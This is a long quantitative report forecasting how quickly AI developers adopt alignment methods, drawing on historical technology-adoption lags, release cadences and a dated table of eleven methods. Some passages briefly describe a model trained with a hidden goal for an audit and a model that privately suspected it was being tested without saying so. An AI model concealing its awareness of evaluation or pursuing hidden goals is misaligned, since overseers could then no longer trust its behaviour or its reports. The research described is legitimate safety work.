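Two other results count against expecting rapid adoption. Technologies introduced later did not get through the early phase faster, even though other research finds that adoption lags have been shrinking. In Kaplan–Meier curves, the second group of countries to take up each technology was not clearly faster than the first, although the last group was. If AI companies behave the same way, the second and third developers to adopt a method may need about as long as the first.

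All 15 energy technologies completed the early phase, so this sample has no failures either. A hazard model for safety technologies would also have very little data. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten finished cases per feature, and the list of safety technologies has ten in total, which is enough to roughly estimate the effect of one feature.

### The formula

With so few cases, a formula with three inputs is about as much as the data can support:

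$$P(\text{adopted by } t) = \pi \times \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t - \ln m}{\sigma}\right)$$

- $\pi$ is the ever-adopted share, the fraction of technologies in the class that reach the stated level of adoption at all.
- $m$ is the median lag among those that do.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of their lags.
- $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the same S-shaped curve as in the car-fleet forecasts.

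The formula uses logarithms because lags can't be negative and a few are very long. On a logarithmic scale, half the median and twice the median are equally far from the median. When $t$ equals $m$, $\Phi$ is one half, so the probability is half of $\pi$. As $t$ grows, the probability approaches but never exceeds $\pi$, much as the use of hybrid corn approached a ceiling in each district.

The quartiles give $\sigma$. In a normal distribution they lie 0.674 standard deviations on either side of the median, so the logarithms of the lower quartile $Q_1$ and the upper quartile $Q_3$ are $1.349\,\sigma$ apart:

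$$\sigma = \frac{\ln(Q_3/Q_1)}{1.349}$$

The Kaplan–Meier quartiles for the safety technologies, 15 and 30 years, give $\sigma = 0.51$. The widest pair that the unfinished cases allow, 11 and 31 years, gives 0.77. For the four software measures, assuming quartiles of 9 and 30 years gives 0.89.

All three inputs in the following example are assumptions, chosen to be round and roughly consistent with the cases:

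- **$\pi = 0.7$.** Ten of the 13 technologies, or 77 percent, have reached a majority. More of them may do so, which would raise the share, but the list leaves out forgotten inventions, which would lower it by an unknown amount.
- **$m = 15$ years.** The ten finished cases have a median of 18.5. The two finished software measures took 7 and 22 years, an average of 14.5, and software was the class that best matched alignment methods.
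- **$\sigma = 0.9$.** This follows the software measures, which vary more than the full list.

Combining $\pi = 0.7$ with the Kaplan–Meier median of 24 years would wrongly penalize the unfinished cases twice, once as slow cases in the median and again as failures in $\pi$.

For a horizon of three years, the calculation is

$$0.7 \times \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 3 - \ln 15}{0.9}\right) = 0.7 \times \Phi(-1.79) = 0.7 \times 0.037 \approx 0.026$$

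or about 3 percent. The next table shows what happens when one input changes at a time.

| Inputs | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi = 0.7$, $m = 15$, $\sigma = 0.9$ | 3% | 8% | 23% |
| $\pi$ lowered to 0.4 | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| $m$ raised to 22 | 1% | 3% | 13% |
| $\sigma$ lowered to 0.5 | less than 0.1% | 1% | 15% |

These figures apply to a typical safety technology, before any adjustment of $m$ for the speed of AI development. After 7 years the formula gives 14 percent, close to the Kaplan–Meier estimate of 15 percent from the record. After 24 years it gives 49 percent, while the estimate is 66 percent. The formula is lower because $\pi$ allows for failures that are missing from the list.

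Over three years, $\sigma$ matters far more than the other two inputs. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the probability by a factor of more than 50, so a forecaster who picks the spread casually could be badly wrong about fast adoption even with a careful estimate of the median. Because no technology on the list took less than seven years, the 3 percent figure comes from the assumed shape of the curve and isn't directly supported by any observed case.

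Sometimes the method is already public when the funder hears of it. If $F(t)$ is the probability of adoption within $t$ years of publication, and $s$ years have passed without adoption, the chance of adoption by year $t$ is

$$\frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}$$

With the assumed inputs, a method that has gone unadopted for three years has about a 15 percent chance of adoption in the next five, compared with 8 percent for a new method in its first five years. The older method's chance is higher because it is already past the years when adoption is least likely.

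### What a small sample does to the forecast

If the 13 technologies were a random sample, the range between the lower and upper quartiles would contain the true median about 91 percent of the time. With the four software measures, even the full range, from 7 years to at least 29, would contain the true median only 88 percent of the time.

Some of the cases are also related, so counting each one as independent would overstate the evidence. Air brakes and automatic couplers spread through the same railways under the same law, and DNSSEC is stalled partly because HTTPS succeeded.

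One standard way to include this uncertainty is to multiply $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, where $n$ is the number of lags used to estimate $m$ and $\sigma$, and to replace $\Phi$ with Student's $t$ distribution with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom, which gives more weight to extreme values than the normal distribution does. If the assumed $m$ and $\sigma$ had come from 13 finished cases, the chance of adoption within three years would rise from 3 percent to 4 percent. With four cases, it would rise to 7 percent, and the chance within 30 years would fall from 55 percent to 51 percent. Having few cases makes both very fast and very slow adoption more likely, so a small sample isn't a general reason for pessimism.

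A cruder calculation avoids the assumed curve. None of the 13 technologies reached a majority within three years. If the true chance were 20 percent, a sample of 13 would contain no such case about 5.5 percent of the time, since $0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$. The record is therefore consistent with any chance from zero to nearly 20 percent, and a forecast of "3 percent" should include that range.

### How well forecasts from past cases have done

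The formula is useful only if old cases help to predict new ones, which researchers have tested in other fields. In the experiment on conflicts described earlier, structured analogies raised accuracy from 32 to 46 percent. Green and Armstrong based these figures on 106 unaided forecasts and 97 from analogies. The analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but their accuracy ranged from 92 percent for a dispute over a dam to 8 percent for a telephone company takeover, where guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

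Experts who had personal knowledge of their analogies were right 49 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for those who relied on other people's accounts. But specialists with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less experience. In 22 cases, experts predicted an outcome that contradicted their own analogies. They were right in 25 percent of these cases, whereas applying the analogies mechanically would have given the right answer in 45 percent. This supports fixing the formula in advance and being slow to overrule it when a particular alignment method seems special.

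A later paper, *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014), reports a smaller benefit, with structured analogies improving accuracy by 8.4 percent on average over unaided judgment for events such as conflicts and epidemics.

Sales of new products are closer to adoption lags, because the forecaster has to predict how a number changes over time. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales*, used 23 consumer electronics products from before 1995, such as fax machines and video recorders, to forecast the American sales of 21 later ones, such as digital cameras and smartphones. They fitted each older product with the Bass model, a standard description of how products spread:

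$$\frac{dY}{dt} = \left(p + q\,\frac{Y}{K}\right)(K - Y)$$

$Y$ is the number of people who have bought the product so far, and $K$ is the eventual size of the market. The coefficient $p$ represents people who buy regardless of what others do, and $q$ represents those who imitate earlier buyers. The researchers applied the older products' values of $p$ and $q$ to the new ones and measured the average error as a percentage of each product's mean annual sales.

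| Source of the forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Curve fitted to the new product's actual sales | 14% |
| Best single older product, chosen with hindsight | 30% |
| Average of all 23 older products | 53% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53% |
| Formula relating $p$ and $q$ to product features | 54% |
| Weighted average of the three most similar | 59% |
| The single most similar | 65% |
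| One chosen at random | 69% |
| Average values from earlier publications | 69% to 103% |

The researchers had rated similarity on 13 attributes, including portability, price relative to income, and whether a small business would find the product useful, but forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly better than those based on a random one. Using several products helped more, though going beyond five or six added little.

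For alignment methods, this is a reason to use the lags of a whole class rather than search for a perfect precedent. The choice of class still matters, because all 44 products were consumer electronics, so even the random choices came from a fairly narrow group.

Green and Armstrong, by contrast, found that pooling all 210 of their experts' analogies gave 39 or 40 percent accuracy, which was worse than using each expert's closest analogy. The type of forecast may explain the difference. Averaging several durations cancels out some of the error in each, but outcomes such as "the strike goes ahead" and "the owners give in" can't be averaged.

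Errors of about 50 percent are large, and the test made the task easier than it would be in practice. Goodwin and colleagues estimated the size of each new market from its actual sales, which nobody would know at launch. For an alignment method, that is like knowing in advance how many developers will eventually adopt it. They also excluded older products with fewer than five years of sales figures, and warn that this can favor successful products.

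None of these experiments tested probabilities like the 3 percent above. In *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) reviewed forecasts made before a product goes on sale. They say a forecast should ideally give a probability distribution for each future date, but found that this is rarely, if ever, done. Researchers have mostly predicted single numbers, often with little data to check them against. In one well-known example, managers judged that satellite television would spread like cable television in the 1980s rather than like color television in the 1960s. The forecast looked promising, but only five later observations were available to test it. So there is no record of whether adoptions given a 3 percent chance happen about 3 percent of the time.

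The review also suggests that analogies may be a poor guide to radical innovations, and it describes a trade-off in choosing them. Recent products resemble the new one more closely but have short sales histories, while older products have long histories from a different market. The electronics test showed the risk of relying on older products, because imitation was stronger among products launched after 1995, even after allowing for the length of their sales records. The formula based on product features could not capture this change, so its estimates of $q$ were too low by 0.26 on average, a large error for a quantity that was below 1 for every product.

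## Adjusting for AI's short development cycles

The 15-year median in the worked example comes from technologies such as railway brakes, car safety devices and web protocols, which took years to design and install. AI developers release new models every few months, so a forecaster has good reason to shorten the median. The forecaster can extrapolate the long-run decline in adoption lags, count product generations instead of years, or split the lag into stages that speed up by different amounts. These methods give medians ranging from seven months to 11 years.

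### Extending the historical trend

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) estimated how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 major technologies in transport, communications, medicine and other fields. The average lag was 47 years (45 in the version published in 2010), with a standard deviation of 39. Countries adopted newer technologies sooner, a trend that began long before computers.

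Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. In their abstract, they report that the lag fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with their results, because the only technologies in the data from after 2000 are the mobile networks 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. The average for everything invented since 1950 is about 17 years, which includes 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars.

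These lags also end earlier than the ones in this report. They run from a technology's invention to when a country starts using it, and majority adoption can come much later. Economists infer roughly when use began from the shape of the country's later usage curve. For the internet, the lowest estimates have a country adopting it nine years before it was invented.

What a forecaster can borrow is the rate of decline. In advanced economies, Fink and colleagues find that the lag shrinks by 0.68 percent for each year later that a technology was invented. The middle starting year of the 13 safety technologies with known lags is 1981. For a method published in 2027, 46 years later, the adjusted median is

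$$15 \times e^{-0.0068 \times 46} \approx 11 \text{ years}$$

If the forecaster uses only technologies invented after 1990, the decline is 7 percent a year and the same formula gives seven months. That steeper rate comes from just 12 estimates, all for 2G, 3G and 4G, and its margin of error includes no decline at all. There are other reasons to distrust it:

- The clock for mobile networks starts at their first commercial launch, whereas the clock for solar power starts with a laboratory cell and the one for electric cars with a prototype. Part of the apparent speed is therefore a difference in definitions.
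- The data end in 2023, so 4G, which launched in 2009, could not have shown a lag of more than 14 years.
- Each network replaced an earlier one, and operators could reuse many of their masts and keep their customers.

Even the gentler trend may not apply to safety technologies. The six on the list that began before 1981 have a median lag of 19.5 years, and the seven that began in 1981 or later have a median of at least 22. Thirteen cases are too few to show that safety technologies are an exception, but they don't support a large reduction. In advanced economies the year of invention explains only about a fifth of the variation in lags, so the type of technology is probably a better guide. Eleven years is a reasonable adjustment for general historical progress, but it doesn't yet account for anything particular to AI.

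### Counting product generations

Carmakers usually add major equipment when they redesign a model. Stability control took 22 model years to become standard on every new series. If we assume a redesign about every five and a half years, that is four redesigns. The equivalent for AI would be four releases.

The release interval, the time between successive major models from one developer, is easy to overestimate if a release is missed. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Fable 5.1 came out between them, on September 1, according to IT之家's *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC's coverage. The intervals were therefore 12 and 10 weeks, so four releases would take about ten months. Omitting Fable 5.1 would give a single interval of five months and an estimate of 20 months for four releases.

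Other developers have similar schedules. The intervals below use release dates collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, up to August 2026.

| Model line | Period | New versions | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT | GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | 6 | 8 weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | first version (April 2026) to 1.2 (August 2026) | 2 | 8 to 9 weeks |
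| Anthropic, Claude Opus | Opus 4 (May 2025) to Opus 5 (July 2026) | 6 | 10 weeks |
| Google, Gemini Flash | 3 Flash (December 2025) to 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3 | 11 weeks |
| Google, Gemini Pro | 2.5 Pro (March 2025) to 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 2 | 23 weeks |

At these rates, four releases take between 7 and 21 months. Some press reports give much shorter intervals. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, states that a major model came out every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026. Those figures combine OpenAI and Anthropic and count all their model lines, so they are a poor measure of how often one company can change how it trains a particular model. Releases also bunch together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed part of the rush in early September 2026 to people returning from summer vacation.

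A bigger difficulty is deciding which AI releases are comparable to a car redesign. Many are more like the minor update a car gets between redesigns. If only whole-number versions count, OpenAI took 13 months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-6, and Anthropic took 14 months to get from Opus 4 to Opus 5. At that pace, four generations would take about four and a half years.

The right unit depends on where the method enters the training process. A method that adjusts a finished model's behavior could go into almost any release. A method that changes pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text, may have to wait for a new base model. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored nearly the same on OpenAI's measure of pretraining, despite coming out almost three years apart. Most of the progress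 in that period came from later stages of training. A funder considering a method like the synthetic training text in *Alignment Pretraining* should therefore ask how often developers redo their pretraining, rather than how often they release models.

Counting generations also assumes that the product cycle causes the delay. This is partly true of cars but badly wrong for some of the software cases. Google's Chrome browser, launched in 2008, had reached version 54 by October 2016, when HTTPS first passed half of page loads in Firefox. Browser makers had released dozens of versions while they waited for website owners to get certificates. Microsoft needed only two major home versions of Windows to adopt address randomization. XP came out a few months after PaX demonstrated the technique in 2001 and didn't include it, but the next version, Vista, did. With counts of two and more than 50 generations,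 neither technology's history would have helped anyone predict the other's.

### Dividing the lag into stages

The two adjustments so far apply a single rate to the whole lag. It is more realistic to suppose that AI speeds up some parts of adoption much more than others. Let the historical lag consist of stages that last $L_1, L_2, \dots$ years, and give each its own compression factor $c_i$, the number by which the forecaster divides that stage's historical duration:

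$$L_{\text{AI}} = \sum_i \frac{L_i}{c_i}$$

Suppose 15 years divide into 3 for gathering evidence, 4 for decisions and rules, and 8 for getting the technology into products. With factors of 6, 2 and 20, the adjusted lag is

$$\frac{3}{6} + \frac{4}{2} + \frac{8}{20} = 0.5 + 2 + 0.4 = 2.9 \text{ years}$$

All six inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured such factors for safety technologies, so the example is useful mainly for seeing which inputs matter.

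| Assumption changed | Evidence | Decisions and rules | Products | Total in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Evidence factor doubled to 12 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.4 | 2.65 |
| Products factor doubled to 40 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Decisions factor doubled to 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Decisions no faster than before | 0.5 | 4 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Products no faster than before | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 10.5 |

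Decisions take up about a quarter of the historical lag but more than two thirds of the adjusted one. Even if developers could put a method into their products instantly, the total would fall only from 2.9 years to 2.5. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer engineering, which says that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. For the same reason, a forecaster shouldn't average the factors. The average of 6, 2 and 20 is 9.3, which would give a lag of 1.6 years, less than the two years that decisions alone take.

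The high factor for products has some support. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports data from Vercel, a company whose customers build web applications. In that data, AI models have a half-life of about six weeks, and most of the traffic goes to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers are software developers, who probably switch more readily than a bank or a hospital would, but the five months assumed here allow some margin for that. The last row of the table is closer to the situation with downloaded models.

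However, this adjustment could remove the same delay twice. The recommended end event already excludes the replacement of old cars, so the eight years must represent the time spent redesigning each product line and refitting equipment such as rail cars. If the historical lags include less of this work than assumed, more of the 15 years belongs to the stages that speed up less.

Evidence may also arrive faster, because AI systems now do some of the research. According to 新智元, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude could lead independently rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Running more experiments shortens the wait for results that a laboratory can measure in a week. It helps less with finding out whether a method prevents a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations, or whether it still works on a more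 capable model that doesn't exist yet.

The factor for decisions is the weakest of the three, and it matters most. A company can decide very quickly when little is required of it. OpenAI published its record of pretraining performance on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic published its own 12 days later, but neither company had to change a model. Short release intervals could make a method that delays a release harder to accept. A four-week delay is trivial in a car redesign that takes five years, but it is half of an eight-week release interval, and a rival may launch in the meantime. If adoption depends on a law, faster model development doesn't make legislators work faster.

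The next table applies each adjustment to the 15-year median and puts the result into the probability formula, keeping $\pi = 0.7$ and $\sigma = 0.9$. The rows on generations treat the whole 15 years as car redesign cycles.

| Adjustment | Median lag | Chance of adoption within 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 years | 3% |
| Trend across all inventions | 11 years | 5% |
| Trend since 1990 | 7 months | 67% |
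| Generations, counting every Fable release | 7 months | 68% |
| Generations, counting whole-number versions | 3.1 years | 34% |
| Stages | 2.9 years | 36% |

The choice of adjustment affects the forecast more than any of the inputs discussed in the previous section. Even with carefully checked historical dates, one assumption about AI can change the answer from 3 percent to 68 percent. The two middle estimates agree closely, mostly by luck, since both rest on round numbers. Stages are still the best basis for a forecast because people can debate each factor separately and replace it when evidence arrives.

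None of the adjustments changes the ever-adopted share $\pi$. Faster releases give a company more chances to adopt a method but no new reason to do so. For example, table saw makers could still have declined to pay for SawStop's brake even if they had redesigned their saws every month.

### Why a shorter lag may bring no relief

The funder cares about $P(L < T)$, the chance that adoption comes before the dangerous systems do. If AI research speeds up everything by a factor $c$, then both sides shrink:

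$$P\!\left(\frac{L}{c} < \frac{T}{c}\right) = P(L < T)$$

If AI's pace shortens the adoption lag and the time until the deadline by the same factor, the probability of adoption before the deadline does not change. A forecaster who divides the lag by five to allow for that pace, but keeps a deadline estimated before the pace picked up, will overestimate the probability.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, offers evidence that the pace of AI development has picked up. It compares 13 OpenAI models released since 2022 on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case code from OpenAI's own files. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

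Nobody knows how to convert a given drop in perplexity into a date for a dangerous capability, so we can't conclude that the deadline is now approaching seven times as fast. The measure also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of data.

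There is also a more ordinary explanation, which gw (2026) gives in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so two years of research took effect together. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly catch-up and may not last. Only about nine months of data follow the change, so it is too early to tell.

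Broader measures show a smaller change. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6 points a year before September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, and by 14 points a year afterwards. The faster trend was still linear in June 2026, where the fit ends, so the index shows a single 2.3-fold increase in the rate of progress rather than continuous acceleration. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of four measures, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that allow a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

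Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for faster research progress, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company meets it when its progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet this threshold very soon. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, read the results and thinks the company has already met it.

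Suppose the dangerous systems were five years away and technical work now goes twice as fast. The deadline moves to two and a half years. Gathering evidence and changing products also take half as long, but executive meetings and parliamentary votes take as long as before, so the adoption lag falls only from 2.9 years to 2.45.

| Further speed-up of technical work | Deadline | Median lag | Chance of adoption in time |
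|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 2.9 years | 51% |
| 2 times | 2.5 years | 2.45 years | 36% |
| 7.1 times | 8 months | 2.1 years | 8% |

The last row takes METR's ratio literally, so it is an extreme case. It gives the same 8 percent chance of adoption in time that the unadjusted 15-year median gave for a five-year deadline. Acceleration makes adoption in time less likely here because it brings the deadline forward more than it shortens the slowest stage. The only remedy may be to reduce the time that decisions take. Before the method is ready, a funder could pay for the engineering trials and cost estimates that executives will ask for, so that the decision stage overlaps with development.

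The deadline could also be later if companies agreed to limits on development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would commit not to cross certain limits until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants to collaborate on shared measures but objects that pretraining loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds later.

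If developers kept such a commitment, $L$ and $T$ would no longer be independent, because the more capable systems would have to wait for the safety work. A method needed to reach the milestone would then be much more likely to be in use in time, while other methods would benefit only from the extra months. For now this is a proposal, so a forecaster should give it a probability rather than build it into the deadline.

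### Methods that go out of date

Fast development can also make a method obsolete before it spreads. Developers may replace it with a better technique or change how they train models so that it no longer applies. Something similar happened to DNSSEC, but it took two decades for HTTPS to provide most of the protection DNSSEC was meant to offer.

AI methods may have much less time. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and its first reasoning models 18 months later. Epoch AI notes that over the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and trained models to write out their reasoning. A method published in 2023 that evaluated only a model's final answer would have had a year and a half before the most capable models began to produce long chains of reasoning that it did not evaluate.

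The forecast can include a constant risk of obsolescence. If methods stay usable for an average of $\tau$ years, the chance that one is still usable after $t$ years is $e^{-t/\tau}$. With $\tau = 3$, a method that would take 2.9 years to reach three leading developers has a 38 percent chance of lasting that long. Across the full distribution of lags (median 2.9 years, $\sigma = 0.9$), about 39 percent of the methods that would eventually have been adopted reach three leading developers before becoming obsolete. This lowers the share of methods ever adopted from 0.7 to about 0.27.

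The three-year figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that slow methods go out of date no faster than quick ones. The calculation still shows why a compressed lag can mislead. If training practices change five times as fast as car designs, methods also go out of date five times as fast, so the forecaster still has to compare the adoption lag with a useful life that has shrunk along with it.

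If developers replace an alignment method with a successor that does the same job better, users are at least as well protected as before, and the original research may have made the successor possible. Forecasters should therefore specify whether they are predicting the adoption of one published method or of any method of that type. The broader forecast is usually closer to what funders care about, but it is harder to score because people can disagree about which methods count as the same type.

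According to a review in the legal journal Jotwell, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if superintelligence one day poses existential risks, anything people do now to prepare will turn out to have been aimed at the wrong thing. The review explains that they are objecting to aggressive safety laws, not to measures against present harms. Their argument applies more strongly to a training method designed for systems five years away than to one that already improves today's models, because developers can adopt the second kind now and revise it as they go.

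### Whether slow adoption in hospitals and cars applies here

Narayanan and Kapoor are better known for arguing that AI will spread slowly. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes invention, which produces a capability such as a language model; innovation, which turns it into a product such as a code editor; and diffusion, in which people adopt the product and adapt their work to it. Faster invention doesn't automatically speed up diffusion. According to the magazine Prospect, the two expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. One reason is safety. Hospitals have tried AI tools that predict conditions such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but the tools often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took longer than expected because roads produce so many unusual situations.

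Consumers have adopted some AI products very quickly. Fink and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT had roughly 500 million monthly users by mid-2023. This doesn't undermine the argument about safety-critical uses, because a bad recipe from a chatbot does far less harm than a missed case of sepsis, which may kill the patient.

The slow adoption of medical AI is only a partial guide to how fast developers will adopt new training methods. Thousands of hospitals have to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to their records and retrain their staff, and each has different patients. Perhaps six companies have to agree to use an alignment method, and they apply it before anyone else sees the model. In Narayanan's terms, the method belongs to invention and innovation, the stages that he and Kapoor agree can move fast. A company can also compare a model trained with the method against one trained without it,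 whereas a hospital can't treat the same patient both ways. If a release goes wrong, the company can withdraw it.

The point about rare situations does apply to alignment methods. A method that makes a model honest in ordinary tests may fail in the unusual cases that matter most, just as a car that handles ordinary intersections may fail when it meets a horse on the highway. If developers take this seriously, they will want a lot of evidence before relying on the method, and the factor of 6 for that stage may be too high. If they don't, they may adopt it sooner and be wrong about what it does. Narayanan's warning about the gap between models and products also applies, since a good result on a test model doesn't show that the method will work in a product.

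The full argument applies when customers have to do something themselves. Suppose a method lets a model flag uncertain answers, but each hospital must rebuild its software to display the flags. Three developers could reach the recommended end event within a year, and most patients would still see no benefit for a decade.

If the danger comes from AI in control of medical equipment or vehicles, slow adoption in hospitals and cars would also delay the deadline. $T$ would then be longer than capabilities alone suggest, and alignment methods would have more time to spread. This doesn't apply to dangers that arise inside AI companies, which already let their models do a growing share of the research. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection to Narayanan and Kapoor. It grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past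 technologies. Forecasters therefore need to define $T$ for a particular danger. An estimate of five years until AI can run a research laboratory is very different from an estimate of five years until hospitals let it run an intensive care unit, even if the same model could do both.

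## How fast alignment methods have been taken up so far

AI developers have adopted several alignment methods since 2022, and the dates of these adoptions allow a more direct comparison than the adjusted lags of older technologies. The first company usually released a model using the method within about six months of publication. Rivals have adopted the methods much more slowly, or their adoption has been harder to see. Training on human feedback is the only method with a public record of use by three leading developers, and it took six and a half years to reach the third.

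### Eleven methods and their dates

The dates below come from papers, release announcements and system cards (the technical reports that companies publish with new models). "None known" means that public documents don't show any use, so a company may be using the method without having disclosed it.

| Method | Published | First released model | First use by another developer | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
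| Training on human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022 (OpenAI, InstructGPT) | March 2023 (Anthropic, Claude) | standard practice |
| Debate | May 2018 | none known | none known | research only |
| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 (Anthropic, Claude) | December 2023 (Google, Gemini, in a loose form) | Anthropic |
| Direct preference optimization | May 2023 | by December 2023 (Mistral, Mixtral) | by April 2024 (Meta, Llama 3) | common in open models |
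| Instruction hierarchy | April 2024 | July 2024 (OpenAI, GPT-4o mini) | none known | OpenAI |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024 (OpenAI, o1) | none known | OpenAI |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 (Anthropic, Claude Opus 4) | none known | Anthropic |
| Interpretability in pre-release audits | March 2025 | September 2025 (Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5) | none known | Anthropic |
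| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | by February 2026 (Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6) | none known | Anthropic |
| Inoculation adapters | June 2026 | none known | none known | research only |
| Evaluation-conditioned training | August 2026 | none known | none known | research only |

In the last column, we assume that the two companies that invented the instruction hierarchy, deliberative alignment and constitutional classifiers still use them, since neither has announced dropping them.

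In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI replaces many of those human judgments with those of an AI that follows a written list of principles. Direct preference optimization trains the model directly on the same kind of comparisons, which removes a complicated step. It is popular with developers who publish their models. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) notes that OLMo, a fully open model, relies on it in training.

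The instruction hierarchy trains a model to prioritize instructions by their source, so that a hidden command on a web page can't override the user or the company that built the app. Deliberative alignment teaches a reasoning model the text of its developer's safety rules and trains it to consult them before it answers. Constitutional classifiers are separate models that screen questions and answers for forbidden content, such as help with chemical weapons.

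Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations. In a March 2025 paper, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers to find it. Some of them used interpretability tools. Six months later, the company used such tools to check a model before releasing it. Interpretability tools can reveal things that the model doesn't write down. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29 percent of test transcripts without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

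Three of the methods have no known use in a released model. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that the judge will spot flaws more easily when an opponent points them out. It has had no known adopter in more than eight years. The other two methods are too new for us to infer much from their lack of adoption. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights on an unwanted behavior so that the main model doesn't learn it, and tests this on open models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training examples by how strict the evaluation was, so that developers can later steer the model toward the behavior associated with strict oversight. Its two experiments are deliberately small.

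The eight methods that reached a released model took a median of about four months from publication to get there. Training on human feedback took 55 months, and each of the others took seven months or less.

### Human feedback, from 2017 to 2023

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested a training method on Atari games and simulated robots. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked closer to the goal. A second model, called the reward model, learned to predict these choices, and the robot practiced until the reward model scored it highly. One simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 choices. The paper estimates that 5,000 choices take a person about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage.

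The main obstacle was therefore the lack of a product to put the method in, not cost. OpenAI didn't test the method on a language model until 2019 or sell access to one until June 2020. Seven months later, in January 2021, it gave customers a trial version of InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. It made InstructGPT the default on January 27, 2022.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the company had applied its alignment research to its product for the first time. OpenAI trained GPT-3 further, using example answers that contractors wrote and their rankings of the model's own answers. The contractors preferred answers from a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The new model also made up facts less often. The extra training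 took less than 2 percent of the computing power and data that GPT-3 had needed. Fortune (2022) reported that test customers also much preferred the new model.

The new training lowered scores on some academic tests, a drop known as an alignment tax. The researchers removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI gave a practical reason for reducing the tax, writing that developers are less likely to adopt alignment techniques that make models worse at tasks people care about.

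The earlier 2022 date relies on a loose definition of the method, however. A footnote in the announcement says that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different" training method. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* says that the earlier model, davinci-002, learned by imitating human-written answers and highly rated samples, whereas davinci-003 was trained against a reward model, as in the 2017 paper. OpenAI released davinci-003 in late November 2022, so by the strict definition the lag to first deployment was 65 months. Before OpenAI explained this, many researchers had attributed the older models' quirks to a method that OpenAI hadn't used on them.

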